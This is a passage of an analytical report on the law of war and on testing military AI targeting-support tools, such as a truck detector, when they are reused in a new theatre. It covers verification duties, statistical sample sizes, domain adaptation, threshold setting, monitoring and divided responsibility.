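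Moving an AI tool to a new theatre can create a legal problem even if the software is unchanged. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, gives the example of a model trained where most fighters belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. The model may learn to recognise fighters by signs of ethnicity, such as style of dress. If an army then uses it in a place where civilians also belong to the first group, the model may label many of them as fighters. The ICRC advises armed forces to use these systems only for tasks and contexts in which they have rigorously tested and reviewed them, which would rule out such a move without further testing and review.

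### The duty to verify targets

A commander has a separate duty under Article 57 of the protocol, whether or not anyone reviewed the tool. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. Wolf thinks this rule is probably also customary law, in which case it binds the United States and Israel too.

He argues that the duty applies at every stage where a mistake could lead to an attack on a civilian:

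- deciding which groups of people or kinds of object are lawful targets
- choosing how to recognise them, for example with soldiers or with software
- choosing the features to look for, such as a uniform or a pattern of phone calls
- applying those features to a particular person or object
- identifying and locating that person or object for the attack.

If the duty covered only the first stage, an army could carefully establish that one factory makes weapons, then bomb from so high that its pilots couldn't tell that factory from similar-looking civilian ones. A soldier who sees an enemy in uniform usually recognises and locates the person at the same time. A system like Lavender separates these steps, so the army has to check both whether it has labelled the right person and whether it has found the person it labelled.

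Wolf shows that much of the duty to take precautions applies to decisions about features and thresholds, which people can make weeks before an attack, with time to test them. This is a more useful focus than the human reviewer, on whom most writing about precautions and AI concentrates.

A precaution is usually considered "feasible" if it is practicable, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf interprets this to mean that a precaution is required when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Suppose an extra check would halve a tool's errors but delay its use by a day. If 200 of every 1,000 people or objects the tool flags are not lawful targets, the check prevents 100 mistakes, but if only 10 are wrong, it prevents five. The delay might be justified in the first case but not in the second. Military disadvantage can't excuse every error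 rate, because attacks that rely on a method that is wrong extremely often, and whose errors reviewers don't correct, may be indiscriminate.

### What a commander must know

A commander can't do this weighing without knowing how often the tool is wrong, so Wolf counts measuring its errors as a possible precaution. He calls the figure the "rate of false positives", but his numerical examples use the share of flagged items that are wrong, which is 1 minus precision. The difference matters when targets are rare, because a tool with a false positive rate of 1 percent can then be wrong about more than nine of every ten items it flags.

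The figure also has to come from the place where the unit is using the tool. Suppose reviewers catch three-quarters of a tool's mistakes and never reject a correct report. Where 80 percent of the tool's reports are correct, the reviewers approve 850 of every 1,000, and 50 of those (about 6 percent) are wrong. In a new theatre where only half the reports are correct, reviewers who catch the same share of mistakes approve 625, and 125 of those (20 percent) are wrong.

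Klonowska cautions that a system's confidence scores don't translate directly into the legal idea of doubt, and that they mean little to anyone who doesn't understand how the system behaves in its current setting. Armed forces have also experimented with hiding reports that score below a preset threshold, so that users reject the system less often. A commander may then never learn how many doubtful reports there were, or who decided to hide them.

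She thinks commanders should ask in each situation whether relying on the system is reasonable. The ICRC advises more specifically that users should check a tool's output against all other reasonably available information, and should never make a legal assessment based on the output alone. The public map that showed the school in Minab seems to count as reasonably available information.

### Supplier, tester and commander

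It can be hard to say who is responsible for a bad strike when several people each knew only part of what went wrong. The truck detector's supplier knows it trained the model on desert video, but not that the army has taken it to a snowy front. The army's tester knows the detector found 90 percent of trucks when analysts checked every report, but not that its reports now go to the artillery. The commander knows about the snow and the artillery, but has seen only a summary of the tests, which the tool passed. All three may have been honest and careful about the part they knew.

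Blanchard and Bruun describe this "many hands problem" in autonomous weapons and expect similar difficulties with decision-support systems. People use these systems throughout the targeting process, so investigators may have to trace a bad strike back to an output that someone accepted weeks earlier from a model nobody can fully explain.

The law is clearest about the state's duties. According to Buchan, a state that buys a system must conduct its own review and can't rely on the opinion of the supplier or another government, partly because it may combine the system with weapons or methods that the supplier never considered. The state must also ensure that everyone acting on its behalf obeys the law of war, so it can't excuse itself by saying that its tester and commander didn't talk to each other.

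Individual responsibility is harder to assign. Assaad and Dorsey stress that commanders remain responsible for verifying targets whatever technology they use. That stops commanders from blaming the software, but it also puts the responsibility on people who didn't choose the training data or the threshold. Klonowska argues that AI moves some authority over what counts as reasonable conduct to the people who design these systems. A criminal court normally has to establish what the accused knew or intended, so it may find it hard to convict a commander who honestly trusted a test report, or an engineer who didn't know the tool was being used for artillery.

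Assaad and Dorsey propose building legal requirements into a system from planning until it leaves service. Planners would identify the legal obligations, designers would make the system explainable and auditable, testers would check compliance, and operators would learn their legal responsibilities as well as the controls. Before buying a system, governments would make its supplier demonstrate compliance. Assaad and Dorsey admit that some protections, such as judging whether civilian harm would be excessive, may be impossible to build into software. Their plan would also need someone to reopen the legal questions when a unit finds a use the designers didn't foresee.

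As a simpler step, the ICRC suggests recording the limits of the testing and giving that record to users. The commander in the example would then have known that the testers had assumed an analyst would check every report.

### Whether existing law is enough

Klonowska notes that no binding treaty specifically governs AI decision-support systems, but that doesn't prove one is needed. Existing law already requires commanders to verify targets and avoid excessive harm to civilians, whether their information comes from a model, an informant or a paper map. Wolf reports a related argument from the Israeli military, which says critics should look at the whole targeting process and that people in it verify targets just as they would without AI.

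A strong argument against treating classification as the main issue is that commanders have the same duties in an attack whether or not lawyers call the software a means of warfare. Commanders also usually know more about the battlefield than a reviewer in a ministry. More reviews might not have prevented the worst reported uses either. Assaad and Dorsey, who are severe critics of Israel's practice in Gaza, accept that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle have passed an Article 36 review, but they think the greater problem was how the army used the tools.

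But a commander's duty is much harder to meet if nobody has prepared for it. Measuring a tool's errors in a new theatre may take days, and may no longer be feasible once a target is on the screen. An earlier legal review could require that measurement while there is still time for it. The claim that people verify targets as before also needs evidence when the number of targets rises faster than the number of people checking them.

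The advocacy group Article 36, named after the provision, wants to go much further. Its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* calls on states to stop using AI systems as a basis for target recommendations until new international rules are in place. A halt would prevent harm from tools that nobody has tested properly, but it would also stop the use of any tools that identify targets more accurately than people do.

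Blanchard and Bruun see three choices for governments and think a reasonable case exists for each. Governments could add decision-support systems to the international talks on autonomous weapons, where participants already have years of expertise but mostly avoid discussing particular technologies. They could start separate talks, which would take time and might produce conflicting rules. They could also take no specific approach to these systems. Without waiting for the others to choose, a state could adopt the ICRC's recommendation as its own policy and review every AI system that informs its decisions to use force or detain people, whether or not its lawyers think Article 36 requires it.

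## Showing that a tool works in its new setting

Even a lawful reuse can fail, so a unit still has to find out whether the tool works in the new setting. Suppose it wants to take its truck detector from desert roads to a snowy valley, with the same drone, to help analysts choose which video to watch first. It could proceed in eight steps:

1. Write down the new use.
2. List everything that differs from the old use.
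3. Decide which of the old test results still apply.
4. Collect and label local images.
5. Reset the threshold.
6. Test the tool with the people who will use it, at the pace they will work.
7. Limit what anyone may do on the basis of its reports.
8. Monitor it, and withdraw it if it gets worse.

American guidance already covers much of this, but a team could easily miss it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) works through the purchase of a targeting tool and finds that the supplementary guidance on testing AI is more specific about operating envelopes and changed conditions than the core documents on buying software.

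### Describing the new use

The description has to be specific enough to test. Testers know what to measure when the description is "Find trucks in daylight colour video from 2,000 to 4,000 metres over this valley, from December to February, so that analysts can choose clips". That description also clearly doesn't cover strikes. "Support reconnaissance in the north" is too vague. Richard and colleagues suggest a mission with similar limits for AI agents.

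The list of differences might include the snow, fewer trucks and less experienced analysts. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that testers generally lack measures of how well a dataset matches the place where a tool will work, so they will have to rely on expert judgement at first to draw up the list.

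The old processing speed figures probably still apply, since the computer and the image size are the same. The old recall figure no longer applies, because trucks look different in snow. If trucks had only become rarer, the unit could have kept the old recall and false positive rate and used them to recalculate precision.

### How many local cases the unit needs

The number of cases needed to estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d*, at 95 percent confidence, is about

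*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

If the unit expects a precision near 80 percent and wants to estimate it to within 5 points with 95 percent confidence, it needs about 246 flagged cases (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05²). Halving the margin requires four times as many cases. In the old test, the detector flagged about 11 percent of tiles, so it would have needed about 2,200 tiles to produce 246 flags.

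Measuring recall takes much more work because it requires a sample of real trucks, including those the detector missed. Estimating a recall near 90 percent to within 5 points takes about 139 trucks. If one tile in 1,000 contains a truck, someone has to look through roughly 139,000 tiles to find that many.

Checking a sample of the discarded tiles is less work but may prove very little. Suppose the detector examines a million tiles, correctly flags 900 trucks and discards about 989,000 tiles. An analyst looks at 3,000 of the discards and finds no trucks. There could still be one truck in every 1,000 discarded tiles, or about 989 missed trucks, which would mean the detector found fewer than half of the trucks.

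The unit could instead drive its own trucks through the valley at recorded times and count how many the detector reports. This is a cheap way to get known targets, but the result will probably be too favourable because an enemy hides its trucks.

A tool can also get a perfect test score and still make errors in use. If its true error rate is *e*, the chance that it gets *n* cases right in a row is (1 − *e*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5 percent when *e* is about 3/*n*. A tool that makes no errors in 300 cases could therefore still have a true error rate of about 1 percent, or about 50 errors in the next 5,000 cases.

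Small tests can also reject good tools. To show with 95 percent confidence that more than 95 percent of a tool's reports are correct, the unit needs 59 correct reports in a row. A tool that is right 98 percent of the time would fail that test about 70 percent of the time. If the unit allows one error, it needs 93 reports, but a good tool is more likely to pass.

### Why battlefield cases count for less

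These calculations assume that cases are independent, meaning that an error on one doesn't make an error on another more likely. Video frames are far from independent. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) kept only every tenth frame of one drone collection because neighbouring frames were so similar.

A standard correction estimates the number of independent cases by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of frames per truck and ρ measures how similar the results for the same truck are, from 0 to 1. Suppose the unit has 240 flagged frames, 20 from each of 12 trucks, and ρ is 0.8. The frames then count as only about 15 independent cases, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points instead of 5.

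Dropping frames still leaves cases that resemble one another, because trucks in one convoy share the same paint, road and weather. A single clear week may also contain no fog at all. The unit would learn more from a few cases on each of many days, in different parts of the valley, than from hundreds on one afternoon. The Department of Defense guidebook adds that AI's behaviour can change abruptly as conditions change, so testers may have to try a wider and more closely spaced set of conditions than they would for other equipment.

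Test cases should also come from places the model hasn't seen. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) set aside one of seven areas in Utah for testing and trained only on images from the other six. This kept streets from the training images out of the test, although one vehicle could still appear in several test images.

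The unit may never learn whether the tool was right about a target. A picture taken after a strike may show a burnt-out truck but not what it was carrying, and the people who know are on the enemy's side or dead. Analysts may have to judge the result from the same intercepts that led to the strike, which would tend to repeat any mistake. Targets that the commander decided not to strike may never be checked again.

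Suppose a unit strikes 300 targets and establishes the truth about 150 of them, of which 135 were correct. Its precision across all 300 could be anywhere from 45 percent, if all the unknown cases were wrong, to 95 percent, if they were all right. Precision among the known cases is 90 percent, but these probably aren't typical, because it is easier to check a strike on open ground than one in a crowded town. More strikes wouldn't narrow the range unless investigators established the truth about a larger share of them.

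### Adapting a tool that does badly

If the detector does badly on the local images, engineers can retrain it. Ideally, they would use thousands of labelled images from the valley, but both studies tested cheaper substitutes.

Fang and colleagues, with funding from the US Army's research laboratory, adapted car detectors to Utah using labels that recorded only whether each Utah image contained a vehicle. Such labels are much easier to produce than ones marking the position of every car. They started with fully labelled aerial images from Selwyn in New Zealand, or from a public collection called DOTA. They trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion, on these and the Utah images, then used it to produce artificial Utah scenes. They labelled these scenes using the generator's internal maps of which parts of each picture corresponded to the word "car". They then trained detectors on the artificial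 scenes and tested them on real images of Utah.

The scores are average precision in percent, and a detection counted as correct if it was within about 1.5 metres of the vehicle's centre.

| Detector | New Zealand images only | After adaptation | DOTA images only | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 53.1 | 69.3 | 52.5 | 75.5 |
| YOLOv5 | 63.2 | 68.8 | 57.6 | 68.5 |
| YOLOv8 | 62.9 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 75.7 |
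| ViTDet | 55.7 | 72.0 | 50.4 | 67.1 |

Every detector improved, by between 4 and 23 points. But the New Zealand detectors had started at least 25.7 points behind those trained directly on labelled Utah images, and adaptation recovered no more than 16.3 points, so they all remained at least 9 points behind. The method also had trouble with vehicles close together, which would matter for a parked convoy, and the researchers tested it only on small civilian vehicles in image squares 14 metres across.

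Eker and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, dealt with a change of sensor: they had colour images of a new place but wanted an infrared detector. They trained several image generators on matching colour and infrared pictures from three drone collections, then used the generators to turn colour images from two other collections into artificial infrared. They added the artificial images to a detector's training data and tested the detector on real infrared images. Of the two new collections, Kust4K had a similar viewpoint to the original three, while VTUAV came from drones flying much lower. The scores are again average precision, but the rules for a correct detection are stricter, so they aren't comparable with the Utah figures.

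| Added to the training data | Kust4K | VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Local colour images | 57.1 | 30.1 |
| The same images in greyscale | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Artificial infrared, from the best method overall | 60.1 | 38.4 |
| Greyscale and artificial infrared together | 62.4 | 40.2 |
| Artificial infrared, from the worst method | 46.3 | 21.1 |
| Real local infrared | 67.5 | 52.3 |

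Converting the colour images to greyscale produced most of the gain on Kust4K. This suggests that the detector benefited mainly from the local roads, angles and vehicle sizes in the images, and less from a convincing infrared look. The infrared look mattered more on VTUAV, where the views were less familiar. Even the best mixtures performed well below real infrared, partly because a colour photograph doesn't show whether an engine is hot.

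The worst method made the detector less accurate than it was without adaptation. It sometimes moved vehicles within the picture, so the original labels pointed to the wrong places. Engineers could discover this by laying the labels over the artificial images, but they would need real infrared images to measure how much accuracy the detector had lost. Artificial images can reduce the number of local images a unit needs for training, but the unit still needs real ones to test the result.

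### Resetting the threshold and testing the operators

Whether or not engineers retrain the detector, the old threshold may be wrong for the valley. The unit should set a new one according to how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The F1 score is a poor basis for this choice because it gives precision and recall equal weight, which seldom matches what decision makers want, according to the Department of Defense guidebook.

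The unit also has to choose the threshold on one set of cases and grade the result on another, since a threshold tuned to one set of images will perform better on that set than on new ones. Fang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on the Utah test images. Even with that advantage, their adapted YOLOv8 detector had a precision of 70 percent and a recall of 76 percent, so it missed about a quarter of the vehicles.

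The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing, requires an independent test set that shares no images with the training data and that testers withhold from the developers. The set must also include examples unlike the training data. The manual doesn't apply to generative AI, so it gives no guidance on reusing a chatbot.

A good score on images doesn't show how well analysts will use the tool. The manual tells testers to examine whether users can predict what a system will do, including when it leaves its expected limits, and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour. For the truck detector, testers could give analysts a normal shift's reports, some of them known to be wrong, and count how many errors they catch. Testers would need about 73 wrong reports to estimate a catch rate near 75 percent to within 10 percentage points. If one report in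 five is wrong, analysts would have to review 365 reports, which would take about 12 hours at two minutes each.

Several analysts would have to share those reports, because one person's results are weak evidence about the rest of the shift. The testers also shouldn't save time by making half the reports wrong, since people who keep finding errors become more suspicious than they would be on an ordinary day. Another group should work through the same video without the tool, so that the testers can tell whether the tool helps.

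Probasco and colleagues want operators to qualify through study, practice and, for lethal uses, examinations. They also want commanders to certify the whole unit frequently, because its surroundings keep changing. Certifying the unit again would be useful after a change of staff, when the software's earlier test results still apply but the operators who were tested have left.

### Deciding whether the evidence is enough

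In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the Pentagon's AI office, propose a way to organise the decision about what these results justify. Their process starts with a claim that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope". Developers break this into smaller claims, such as "the detector finds at least 80 percent of uncovered trucks in snow", and collect evidence for each.

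The process has three phases. In the first, developers describe the need, the system, its scope and its foreseeable misuse, and plan what evidence they will collect and who will review it. In the second, they run tests, fix problems and test again until the people responsible accept the case. In the third, which lasts as long as the system is in use, its users monitor it and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever they identify a new risk.

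The framework's definition of assurance is its most useful part for reusing a tool. Assurance holds only within the defined scope, so taking the detector to the valley would end it even if nobody had changed the code. The framework also lets a team reuse existing safety, security and legal documents, so the team might not have to run the same test for several offices.

But the framework sets no minimum performance or maximum risk, and it doesn't assign responsibilities. A team could define a very broad scope, set a low standard and still complete every step. Kapusta and colleagues say programmes will need more detail before they can apply it. It would work best if the people who approve the evidence were not the people who want the tool.

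The unit could adopt the detector in stages, first running it without showing its reports to anyone who might act on them, then letting analysts use it to sort video. Using the reports to nominate targets would be a new use and would need its own tests, as well as separate evidence about each truck. Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to keep any deployment reversible and to set criteria for continuing it. In the valley, one criterion might be that analysts keep finding more trucks with the detector than without it.

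### Common rules and records

Units that share a tool may act on its output differently. Kreps imagines two allied teams with the same surveillance feed. One fires as soon as the system makes a recommendation, while the other waits for a person to review it. As a result, the strike is late, both teams watch the same place, and aircraft waste fuel. She wants armed services and allies to agree on which levels of confidence call for acting, reviewing or collecting more intelligence.

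Such an agreement would make their behaviour more consistent, but it wouldn't make their error rates equal. Reports scored 0.9 might be right 90 percent of the time in the desert and 60 percent in the valley. If both units may act at 0.9, one accepts an error rate of 10 percent and the other 40 percent. The allies would do better to agree on how often reports in each band must be correct, then let each unit find the score that meets this standard locally. They would have to share their error rates to do this, and some might refuse.

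Kreps also proposes giving several units the same inputs during exercises and comparing what they do. This is an easy way to find inconsistencies between units. If the organisers include cases with known answers, they can also find mistakes that all the units share.

The log she proposes, which records the model version and evidence behind each recommendation, is easier to defend. She argues that without one, commanders can't diagnose mistakes or explain why a strike happened. Software can write most of the log automatically, so it should take analysts little time. If it also included the place, sensor and task, someone could compare the detector's results before and after the move to the valley. The log can't show that the evidence was true, however.

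### Monitoring and withdrawal

The Department of Defense manual requires a plan for monitoring a system after units receive it, including criteria for when to test it again. Testers must also support promptly detecting changes in the data and returning the system to an earlier version or a safer mode.

Comparing recent images with the training images can give an early warning, and it needs no labels. But a change in the images doesn't always make a detector worse, so someone still has to check its output.

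Suppose the detector's precision is 80 percent, and an analyst checks 50 randomly chosen reports a week. The unit investigates if 34 or fewer are correct. By chance alone, this will happen in about 3 percent of weeks, or once or twice a year. If precision falls to 60 percent, the check has about a 90 percent chance of detecting the fall in the first week. If it falls only to 75 percent, the chance is about 16 percent a week, and detection takes six weeks on average. (This assumes independent reports, so in practice the check will be less reliable.)

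Checking the tool's reports won't reveal the trucks it missed. A week with few reports may mean that the enemy has left or that its new camouflage works. The unit could test for misses by continuing to drive its own trucks through the valley, with whatever camouflage it has seen the enemy use.

Returning to an earlier version helps after a bad update, but not if the snow is the problem. In that case the fallback is for analysts to watch the video themselves, which is possible only if the unit still has enough people who can do it. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) recommends deciding on cautious fallback behaviour in advance, especially for systems that may lose contact with their operators.

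### Secrecy, cost, the enemy and urgent need

Each of these measures gets harder in a war, though not for the same reasons.

| Measure | Secrecy | Cost | An adapting enemy | Urgent need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local test | The supplier may not have clearance to see the images | Many hours of labelling | Results go out of date | The unit may have time for only a few dozen cases |
| Artificial training images | They may replace some images that nobody can share | Computing, and a real test afterwards | Engineers can add new camouflage once they have seen it | Retraining may take too long |
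| Trial with operators | Outside testers need clearance | Takes analysts away from their work | Testers can include decoys | A short trial can use yesterday's video |
| Assurance case | Reviewers may not see all the evidence | Staff to write and review it | Needs frequent revision | A one-page version is possible |
| Limits on authority | Users may not know the reasons for them | Some useful reports go unused | Separate evidence makes deception harder | A commander can set them at once |
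| Common confidence rules | Allies may hide their error rates | Long negotiations | Decoys can aim for the highest band | Allies must agree beforehand |
| Records | A captured log reveals methods | Storage and protection | They help analysts notice new tricks | Little delay if automatic |
| Monitoring | The right answer may be in another agency's files | Permanent staff | Detects a trick only after it has worked | Matters most when testing was short |

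The enemy is the hardest problem because sample size calculations hold only if future cases resemble the tested ones. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* warns that an adversary can search for the conditions that testing missed, for example with decoys or false sensor signals. Suppose the detector finds 95 percent of uncovered trucks but only 20 percent of those under a certain kind of net. If 5 percent of the trucks in the test have these nets, the detector's recall in the test is 91 percent. Once the enemy works this out and covers every truck, recall falls to 20 percent, however many cases the test contained. Testers should therefore spend some of their time trying to fool the tool, and report those results separately.

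Cost is a reason to test the most dangerous uses first. The Department of Defense guidebook says that AI is expected to need more rounds of testing, and that programmes must keep test teams and equipment they would once have cut after delivery. A brigade that only wants to sort video shouldn't have to pay for the evidence that a strike would require. Several brigades could also share a set of test images, as long as each adds some from its own area.

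Secrecy can prevent one unit from learning about another's failures. Probasco and colleagues want a safety officer in each unit to document incidents, and armed forces to consider publishing some of the reports. An officer could leave out the images and the location and report only that the detector missed trucks under nets in fresh snow. Even that might help an enemy, so many reports would probably have to stay on classified networks, where other units with the same detector could still read them.

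Urgent need is the best reason to accept weak evidence. A unit with one evening to prepare can write a one-sentence description of the use, check 30 varied cases and switch on the log. Even if the tool makes no errors in those 30 cases, its true error rate could still be about 10 percent. That may be acceptable for deciding which video to watch first, or for warning a crew that would otherwise get no warning in time. The evidence is far too weak for choosing what to bomb. The unit should keep collecting cases after the first night.
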